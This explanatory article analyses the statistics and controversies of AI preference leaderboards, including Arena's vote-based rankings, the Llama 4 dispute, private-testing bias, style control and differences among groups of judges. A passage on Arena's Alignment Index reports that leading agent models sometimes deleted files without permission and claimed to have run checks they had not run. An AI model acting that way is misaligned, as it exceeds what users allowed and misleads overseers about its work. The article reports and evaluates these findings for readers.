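The last column is calculated from the point gaps and counts a tie as half a win. Even the model in 100th place would match or beat the leader in a large share of comparisons. Arena has more than enough votes to show that the leader is ahead, but a buyer might reasonably choose whichever model is cheaper.

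Arena uses a cautious rule that calls two models tied if their possible ranks overlap. Taken literally, the rule ties the first model with the fourth, because both could be third, even though their intervals don't touch. It also ties the second with the third, which are 11 points apart. If their errors are independent, the margin of error on that gap is √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 points, so the gap is significant by the usual test. Some caution makes sense on a list of more than 300 models, where many pairs would pass the usual test by luck. It also makes sense because the leader has the fewest votes of the top ten, and a score with a large error is more likely to reach the top by chance.

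How many votes would it take to separate two models? Suppose that A's true win rate against B is p. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level (a "power" of 80%), an organiser needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

decisive votes between them. That is about 780 votes for a true win rate of 55%, and about 4,900 for 52%, which is a gap of 14 points. The nearly 400 comparisons mentioned earlier are enough only if the observed rate is at least 55%. A test of that size would miss a true 55% about half the time, because the observed rate is as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

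Arena seldom pairs any two given models, so most of the evidence comparing them is indirect. If they never meet, and only face opponents of similar strength whose scores are well known, each needs about twice as many votes as a head-to-head comparison would take. To confirm a 52% win rate, each needs 9,800 decisive votes, or about 13,000 votes in total if a quarter are ties. Many of the leading models have more than that. But confirming the top model's 4-point lead over second place would take roughly 60,000 decisive head-to-head votes, and the top model has 4,273 votes in total, including ties and votes against all other opponents.

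### Removing the most influential votes

Huang and colleagues asked whether removing a very small number of votes could change which model ranked first. There were too many possible sets of votes to try them all, so they used an approximation.

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Pair the leader with each other model, starting with the closest.
3. Estimate how much the gap between the two would change without each vote. The method uses the slope of the fitted model for this, which avoids fitting the scores again for every vote.
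4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit such as 1% of the data.
5. Fit the scores again on the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

Because of the final step, every ranking change the method reports is certain. But the estimates may miss a set of votes that would have changed the ranking, so a ranking is not necessarily stable just because the method found no change. The method runs on a personal computer in less than three minutes for about 50,000 votes.

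They applied it to several arenas run by the same organisation, to MT-bench (a set of 80 designed questions) and to two sports.

| Data | Who judged | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
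| Search Arena | Public | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Model judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The Bradley–Terry model gives such upsets a lot of weight because each vote pushes a model's score by the difference between the actual result and the expected one. A model with a 400-point advantage should win 91% of the time, so a win pushes its score up by 0.09 and a loss pushes it down by 0.91. A single careless vote against it can therefore cancel ten wins over similarly weak opponents.

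Huang and colleagues suggest that apparent differences on leaderboards may be due to noise. The number of votes removed is weak evidence for this, because the method deliberately picks the votes whose removal most affects the ranking. Suppose A beats B in 5,098 of 10,000 votes, a lead of 196 that just passes the 1.96 rule. Deleting 197 of A's wins, less than 2% of the data, reverses the order. Deleting 197 votes at random would, like ordinary noise, affect both models, so the lead would typically shrink by 4, give or take 14, and A would stay well ahead.

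The two removals out of 57,477 votes show that the two GPT-4 versions were practically level, which confidence intervals should also reveal. The basketball data support this reading, since removing 17 games changes the top team even though games are decided by points rather than opinions. Any ranking has this weakness when its leaders are nearly tied.

Huang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also tested rankings based on confidence intervals and found cases where a sole leader lost that status after a few votes were removed. But any cut-off will have cases that barely pass it, so this too is to be expected when there is only just enough evidence for a lead.

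They think that MT-bench may be more stable because experts judged its carefully designed questions. That is possible, but MT-bench had only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that stability depends on the size of the score gaps. MT-bench was also fairly stable when a model replaced the experts as judge, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. A better test would have experts and the public judge the same two closely matched models on the same prompts.

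Their practical advice is still sound. They recommend asking voters how confident they are, which could be used to weight their votes, and filtering out prompts that cannot separate good models. For example, Arena users often ask for film recommendations, and two good models may give lists that differ only in taste.

### Changed votes and careless votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed the leader by reversing 3 votes, removing 5 or adding 9. Huang and colleagues needed only 2 removals, so these counts are the smallest the search found and may not be the smallest possible. For WebDev Arena, the newer search found a set of 179 removals, while the older one found a set of 18. The newer search also found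 that 12 reversals were enough. One reversal has roughly the effect of two removals, so about 24 removals should have been enough, and the search probably missed a much smaller set. The two papers may also treat ties differently.

Their other results help to separate bad luck from deliberate selection. Changes to randomly chosen votes barely moved the overall order. When they required the challenger's whole confidence interval to lie above that of the model it overtook, they needed on average 13 times as many changes. Some datasets still failed this stricter test with changes to less than 5% of the votes. So a reader who ignores gaps within the intervals avoids most of the problem, though not all of it, and someone who can choose which votes to add or alter remains a threat. (The next section deals with deliberate manipulation.)

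Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed whole models, along with all their comparisons. Removing an influential model could reorder many of the others, because their relative rankings depended partly on their comparisons with it. This matters in practice because Arena retires old models.

Careless voting is a more ordinary risk than the loss of a few carefully chosen votes. Huang and colleagues describe a 2025 case study by Zhao and colleagues, who replaced 10% of the votes with random ones and found that two models could move by up to five ranks. Five ranks can be a very small difference in score, since the twelve models from 33rd to 44th place on the late-2026 leaderboard all score between 1,474 and 1,476.

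If 10% of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 55% becomes 0.9 × 55% + 5% = 54.5%, and the gap between the two models' scores shrinks from 35 points to 31. An organiser then needs about 23% more votes to detect it. Between closely matched models, random votes mainly make the difference harder to detect, without favouring either model. Large gaps shrink by more, and the same share of random votes reduces a true gap of 400 points to 327. A strong model that often meets weak opponents therefore loses more points than an equally strong one that mostly meets its peers, and this could change their order however many votes Arena collects.

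### A company that ranks its customers

By June 2026, according to Arena (2026), the site had more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The company had raised $150 million in January. Its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how users respond to models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that annualized revenue had reached $100 million, more than triple the December figure. Customers pay according to use, so this income is not guaranteed to recur.

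Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This does not show that paying improves a model's rank. Arena has published the code that calculates its leaderboards, so others can check the calculations for favouritism using the votes it releases. But the code doesn't reveal how often each model appears or which unreleased versions a developer tested privately first. Paying customers also get detailed information about what voters like, which they can use to train their models to suit voters.

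### From preferences to behaviour

Arena has begun to supplement votes with other evidence. In July 2026 it launched a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as preference. The same month, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which gives new models an automatic score until they have enough human votes. In September, Arena found that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, which suggests caution about using models as judges.

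Arena made a larger change for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A typical coding task takes Claude Fable 5.2 an hour at its highest setting, and few users would wait for two agents to finish the same job just to vote. The agent leaderboard, which Arena launched in June 2026, instead uses signs of success or trouble in real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again.

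Such signs can mislead if they are poorly defined. Arena's measure of steerability originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake straight after the user corrected it. This gave models that made many mistakes many chances to pass, and gave no credit to models that got things right the first time. In September, Arena changed the definition to cover every turn it could judge. In October, it fixed a similar fault in its measure of command-line errors, and many models' scores changed.

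A combined score can also hide where a lead comes from. In November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on about a million sessions, put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points. But on the index's task-completion component, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 1,346 points, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 with 1,334. Most of Fable's lead over Opus must therefore come from the other components, which measure praise and complaints from users, steerability and reliable use of the command line. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet.

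The Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, departs furthest from the original vote. It covers 27 models in 90,000 agent sessions and counts failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and claims to have finished work that was not done. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better. But Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

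Votes are poorly suited to finding failures of this kind. A user who reads that all the tests passed will probably be pleased, and can't penalise the agent for inventing a check unless they know it did. Counting instances of the behaviour avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide what the user had authorised, which is not always clear from a short instruction.

Comparing models on rare failures also requires large samples. The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. If one model took unauthorised actions in 1% of its sessions and another in 1.5%, Arena would expect to see about 33 and 50 cases. The standard error of that difference is about 9 cases, so a gap of 17 would fall just short of the 1.96 rule, even though the second model would be 50% more likely to do something its user had not allowed.

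## Llama 4: what happens when models are tuned and selected for votes

Developers advertise high rankings on Arena's leaderboard, so they have a reason to build models that win votes. They can tune a model by training it to write the kind of answer voters prefer. They can also test many versions and publish only the best score. In April 2025, Meta's release of its Llama 4 models started a public dispute about both practices.

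### The version that voters saw

Meta's announcement of 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd*, reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1,417 on LMArena (now Arena). That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Maverick model that the public could download was a different version, and the announcement did not explain this.

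People who tried the released model soon reported that it performed differently from the one on LMArena. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoji. LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Many models on the list had nearly the same score, so the fall of 30 places is a poor guide to the size of the gap between the two versions.

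LMArena complained that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But LMArena was also partly at fault, because LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, had published a policy a year earlier that limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. The experimental version should not have been listed unless Meta offered it through some public service.

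Meta therefore advertised one model with another model's score. The evidence does not show that Meta trained its models on benchmark questions, an accusation that Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied. He said users were seeing uneven quality because hosting services had not yet set the models up properly. That may explain some early complaints, but not the difference in style. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

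### The best of 27 versions

Later in April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused LMArena of letting a few large companies distort the ranking. The paper acknowledges that many of its researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers sampled comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate image leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker, and Meta's may be unusually high because the company was about to release Llama 4.

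A developer could test such versions anonymously, receive the scores in private and release whichever did best. This inflates the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that 27 versions have the same true score, and that each measured score contains a chance error with standard error σ. The probability that one error is below x is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all 27 are below x is Φ(x/σ)²⁷. To find the typical size of the largest error, set this to one half:

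Φ(x/σ) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, so x ≈ 1.95σ.

The largest of the 27 errors averages slightly higher, at 2.0σ. LMArena used to publish the scores of privately tested models after 2,000 votes. If those votes are decisive and the opponents are evenly matched and well measured, σ is about 8 points, so a developer that publishes the best of 27 scores gains about 16 points on average by luck alone. The gain rises slowly with the number of versions tested, from 12 points for 10 versions to 18 for 50.

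Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above would give about 14, so LMArena is right about its approximate size.

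When the versions really differ, most of the winner's lead may be real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the chance error is still 8, the best of 27 will score about 43 points above the average version, of which about 37 points are real and 6 are luck. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. This is true for those 37 points, provided that the developer releases the winning version and that users want what voters want. But a competitor that tests only one version can't pick the best of several, which is why Singh and colleagues consider the system unfair.

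LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If LMArena pools old and new votes, another 2,000 would halve a bias of 16 points, and another 18,000 would reduce it to less than 2 points. But by then the developer has already advertised the launch score. New votes also cannot correct the score of a version the developer never releases.

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. But this does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors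 if the errors are independent, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### Secrecy and unequal access

LMArena's 2024 policy openly allowed developers to test unreleased models under anonymous labels and learn the results in private, but it did not mention testing several versions at once. Singh and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call private testing an undisclosed policy. In its reply to them, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions at once, which implies that the rule had been unclear.

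The evidence for favouritism is weaker. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that LMArena had told only some developers about private testing. But the laboratories may have known about it and not used it. LMArena said that any developer could submit as many versions as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

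The two sides also disputed how much of the site's data went to each kind of developer, but their figures are close. Singh and colleagues estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% of the data and fully open-source models another 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%. LMArena's own figure for all open models was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure that LMArena objected to left out the open-weight models.

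Companies had very unequal access to the data. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. A single model from one of them appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on some days, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That motive is reasonable, but the practice still gives the leading companies more information about what voters ask. A developer that runs its own model also receives every prompt sent to it, while one that relies on another company to run its model may have to request a 20% sample.

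These prompts are useful partly because people repeat themselves, so a developer with last month's prompts can predict some of next month's. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying the share of training examples that came from Arena. They used a model to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

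| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than lucky selection could add. LMArena objected that no person had judged these answers, so the result can't establish how people would vote. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but it may not hold for models trained to suit the test, just as translation metrics overrate systems that select their output with a similar metric. The rest of the training data also included mathematics, code and multilingual tasks, so ordinary chat data from another source might have produced part of the gain. The experiment makes it plausible that companies could gain from training on Arena data, but it is not evidence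 that any did.

Singh and colleagues had stronger evidence about the removal of old models. They found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

### What Arena changed

In September 2025, Arena began to label scores "preliminary" for models it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, adds a rule that fits the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

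Developers may still test several versions and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every tested version's score permanently and to limit how many versions each company could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. The policy includes neither measure. With a limit of three, the gain from luck in the earlier example would fall from 16 points to about 7. LMArena could remove this gain by counting only the votes cast after a developer has chosen which version to release.

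### Manipulated votes

People can also distort the ranking by voting dishonestly. Min and colleagues showed in 2025 that a few hundred added votes could move a model's rank, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues later found ways to do it with fewer. Neither study shows that anyone has done this, and outsiders would struggle to find out because Arena removes suspicious votes from the data it publishes.

Arena has several defences. It screens out automated traffic and limits how many votes can come from one internet address. In July 2025, it strengthened a filter for conversations in which a user asks a model to reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September, it began to discard votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, which may also exclude some careless voters.

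### Style control

None of these measures affects a developer that honestly enters a model trained to write long, attractive answers. For this problem, Arena uses style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced eight months before the Llama 4 dispute. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, in the same way that Arena later corrected for the position of the answers:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

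p is the probability that model A's answer beats model B's. The z terms measure the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each starts as a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B), so 20 extra tokens (short pieces of text) matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalises the differences to make them comparable. The program estimates the γ coefficients together with the models' scores, so a long-winded model's score no longer benefits from a general preference for longer answers.

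Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual after normalising, an answer one unit longer would beat an equally good one 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, or 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length.

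The correction moved some models a long way and others not at all. These are ranks on the overall leaderboard of August 2024, where several models could share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
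| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had tied with the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, while Grok-2 mini fell from fifth to 13th.

Style control made less difference for the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, lowering it only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd. So part of what Meta had tuned must lie outside the four features that style control adjusts for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published the same month, added emoji and tone to the formula. It used a model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. With these additions, the experimental Maverick dropped further, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

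Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time. One such answer gave several paragraphs of excited biography in response to a question about which actor had owned a certain dog. But the coefficients for tone were small compared with the one for length (0.03 for a very positive tone, 0.24 for length), and the coefficient for emoji was practically zero. Emoji, the most noticeable feature of Maverick's answers, therefore probably won it few votes by themselves.

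### Whether formatting is part of quality

Style control may discount qualities that readers are right to value. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps, and a long guide is easier to search if it has headings. LMSYS acknowledges a similar problem with length. Explaining each step in a reasoning problem makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and the formula can't separate the two effects. If the explanation won the vote, style control wrongly credits some of its value to length, and a model that explains its reasoning well loses points it deserved. Refusals may also distort the estimate, because they are usually short and often disappoint the user, which makes length look more valuable than it is.

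The formula also applies the same coefficients to every prompt, although headings help in a long guide but clutter a short reply. Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it stopped using style control by default on the search leaderboard. Style control is the default on the text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

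The uncorrected ranking is a better guide to which model's answers people will choose as written. The corrected ranking estimates which model's answers they would choose if length and formatting were equal, so it suits a company that will specify the style of answers itself. Neither ranking measures whether a confident, well-written answer is correct, and a developer can still tune a model for qualities the correction doesn't account for, such as flattery.

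LMSYS proposed randomised trials to isolate the effect of style. An experimenter could show the same content to some voters as plain paragraphs and to others with headings and lists, so that any difference in votes would come from the layout. The experimenter could also test whether the layout was useful by asking readers to find a fact or carry out the instructions.

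## Writers, ordinary readers and population samples: whose judgement counts

Style control corrects for voters' average taste, but readers' tastes differ. If an organiser pools the votes of readers who want different things, the result depends on how many of each kind took part.

### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) measured how far two groups of readers can differ. They asked 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which consisted of 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the required content. The researchers also made separate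 versions of GPT-4o for 30 of the authors by fine-tuning it (training it further) on each author's complete works.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. They compared one human passage with one AI passage without knowing which was which. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and they could not declare a tie. They chose which passage was better written and, with the real author's original in view, which better captured that author's style.

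The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. For the style of the fine-tuned models, the writers' odds ratio is 8.16. This figure divides the odds of choosing the AI passage, p/(1 − p), by the odds of choosing the human one, (1 − p)/p, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The writers actually chose the AI passage 74% of the time, or by about 2.9 to 1. The same conversion gives these shares:

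| Question | Judges | Chose AI (prompted models) | Chose AI (fine-tuned models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Writers | 29% | 74% |
| Style | General readers | 51% | 80% |
| Quality | Writers | 27% | 58% |
| Quality | General readers | 57% | 70% |

The groups disagreed most clearly about the quality of the prompted models' prose. Writers preferred the human passage by nearly three to one, while general readers preferred the AI passage by about four to three. Both results were statistically significant, so a developer who asked only writers would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who asked only general readers. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin.

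The writers may have recognised AI prose and marked it down, in which case the comparison was not really blind for them, or they may simply have disliked the clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the less the writers liked it, and this link was much weaker among general readers. Three measured features of the prose, including the density of clichés, accounted for only about a quarter of the link among writers.

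The experiment tested short imitations by models from 2024, so it provides little evidence about whole novels or original work. The fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, while the human imitators' instructions included 20 extracts.

### Telling human text from machine text

Earlier research tested whether readers could recognise machine prose. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 untrained online workers guess whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, no better than chance. Different workers cited the same feature, such as spelling mistakes or a formal tone, as evidence for opposite conclusions. They also commented on form nearly twice as often as on content. Brief training with examples raised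 accuracy on GPT-3 to only 55%.

Newer studies mostly agree that people struggle to tell AI writing from human writing. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not distinguish AI news from human news. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, finds that professionals often fail too. In one study it covers, university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges in live chats took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona. But experience with language models helps. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used them daily for writing identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy.

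AI prose contains detectable signs of its origin. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) shows that the best current models identify AI prose about as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. Most untrained readers miss these signs. If two models differ only in ways that such readers don't notice, recruiting more of them will not help tell the models apart.

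### HUMAINE: a sample of the population

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, Prolific's attempt to measure the preferences of a whole population. The study recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. Participants had to send at least three messages before they could judge the models.

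They then picked an overall winner, or a tie, and did the same for four separate dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model handled the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety

The researchers chose these four after a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings were so closely correlated that the qualities were hard to tell apart. The final four may still overlap, since someone who enjoys a model's manner may also rate its reasoning higher.

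To combine the votes, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties and the judge's background:

η = θ_A − θ_B + (u_A − u_B)/√3

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν.

θ is a model's general score. u is the sum of three adjustments to that score, for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics, and dividing by √3 keeps the three together on the scale of one. ν reflects how readily people declare ties. If η is 0.2 for a young judge and ν is 0.22, A wins 54% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 36%. For an older judge η might be −0.2, which swaps the wins and losses.

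When a group has cast few votes, the program pulls that group's adjustment towards zero, so that a few odd votes don't distort the estimate of the group's taste. It then weights the groups by their share of the census population. Because the formula adds the three adjustments, it can't represent a taste found only among, say, young conservatives.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Age divided the judges most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older judges and came first among them in both countries.

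The age effect is probably real. Chance alone will move some models up and down between groups, but it should change the ethnic and political rankings at least as much as the age rankings, because the ethnic and political groups are smaller on average. Magistral also ranked lower among older groups in both countries.

Judges declared a tie in 10% of overall verdicts but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom raise these topics. Someone evaluating safety would need to give participants conversations that raise them, even if the sample of participants is representative.

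By July 2026, HUMAINE covered 54 models. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 38th, although it came second on GPQA Diamond. Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, which OpenAI built for everyday business tasks, ranked 27th. In 199 conversations that compared the two directly, judges who preferred one model on task performance chose Terra 74% of the time. Some judges complained that Sol's answers were too brief. These results are weak evidence about Sol's ability on hard problems, because fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations involved technical help.

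### When the mix of judges decides the winner

Arena's voters, by contrast, select themselves, and the site does not weight their votes to match any population. Suppose one group of judges prefers model A to model B 60% of the time, and another prefers it 42% of the time. If the first group makes up a share w of the judges, A's win rate is

0.60w + 0.42(1 − w) = 0.42 + 0.18w.

A's overall win rate is above 50% only if w, the first group's share of voters, is more than 0.08/0.18, or about 44%. On a website that draws 70% of its voters from the first group, A would win 54.6% of the time. In a survey that draws 30% from that group, A would win only 47.4% of the time, so B would be ahead. The winner depends on who was asked as well as on the models. More votes would narrow the website's margin of error around 54.6% but would not move the result closer to 47.4%.

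An organiser who knows each voter's group can correct for this by weighting the votes, though this makes the result somewhat less precise. If the website has 1,000 votes, weighting them to match the survey's population raises the standard error from 1.6 points to 2.1, because 300 voters then represent 70% of the population.

Weighting corrects only for traits the organiser has recorded. HUMAINE's quotas leave out gender and education, and people who sign up for paid online studies may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as how much they already use AI. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited samples matter, because it sells access to them. Arena's visitors are less representative of the public, but they may resemble habitual chatbot users more closely. A company that makes a homework helper should care more about teenagers' votes than about those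 of either sample.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Averaging works well if people disagree mainly by accident. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines this kind of noise as a mismatch between the verdict someone reports and what they really think, caused for example by fatigue, inattention or unclear instructions. If such errors are independent, they cancel out over many votes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues instead that people usually give their best judgement and that several answers can be right. In that case, an average hides who prefers which answer, which the organiser needs to know.

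The average of many human votes can be stable whether individual disagreements are accidents or differences in taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human votes into random halves, and the two halves gave nearly identical results (a reliability of about 0.97). Random halves contain the same mix of people, so they would match in either case.

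Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagreed in two large collections of human preferences between AI answers. Annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these cases and noted the likely causes, often more than one per case. Answer length played a part in 38% of cases in the first sample and 44% in the second, and errors in only 14% and 24%. Many other cases came from vague prompts that could be read in different ways, with each answer based on a different reading. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference. That is plausible, but they inferred the reasons from the texts, and the same person might choose differently if asked again.

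Organisers can check this by asking the same people to judge the same items again. If everyone had the same leanings on an item, and the same degree of doubt, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with their own earlier verdict. If people agree with each other less often than that, there are stable differences between them.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, in tasks such as deciding whether a message was offensive. People changed their own label in 25.8% of cases, and two different people disagreed in 33.3%, so about three quarters of the disagreement between people could come from individuals being inconsistent. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so the share may be different for easier ones.

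Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures to sort individual texts into subjective ones, where people differ but each is consistent, and ambiguous ones, where people also contradict themselves. The attempt failed. Two researchers classified the texts by reading them, but their classifications did not match the measured agreement, and they often disagreed with each other.

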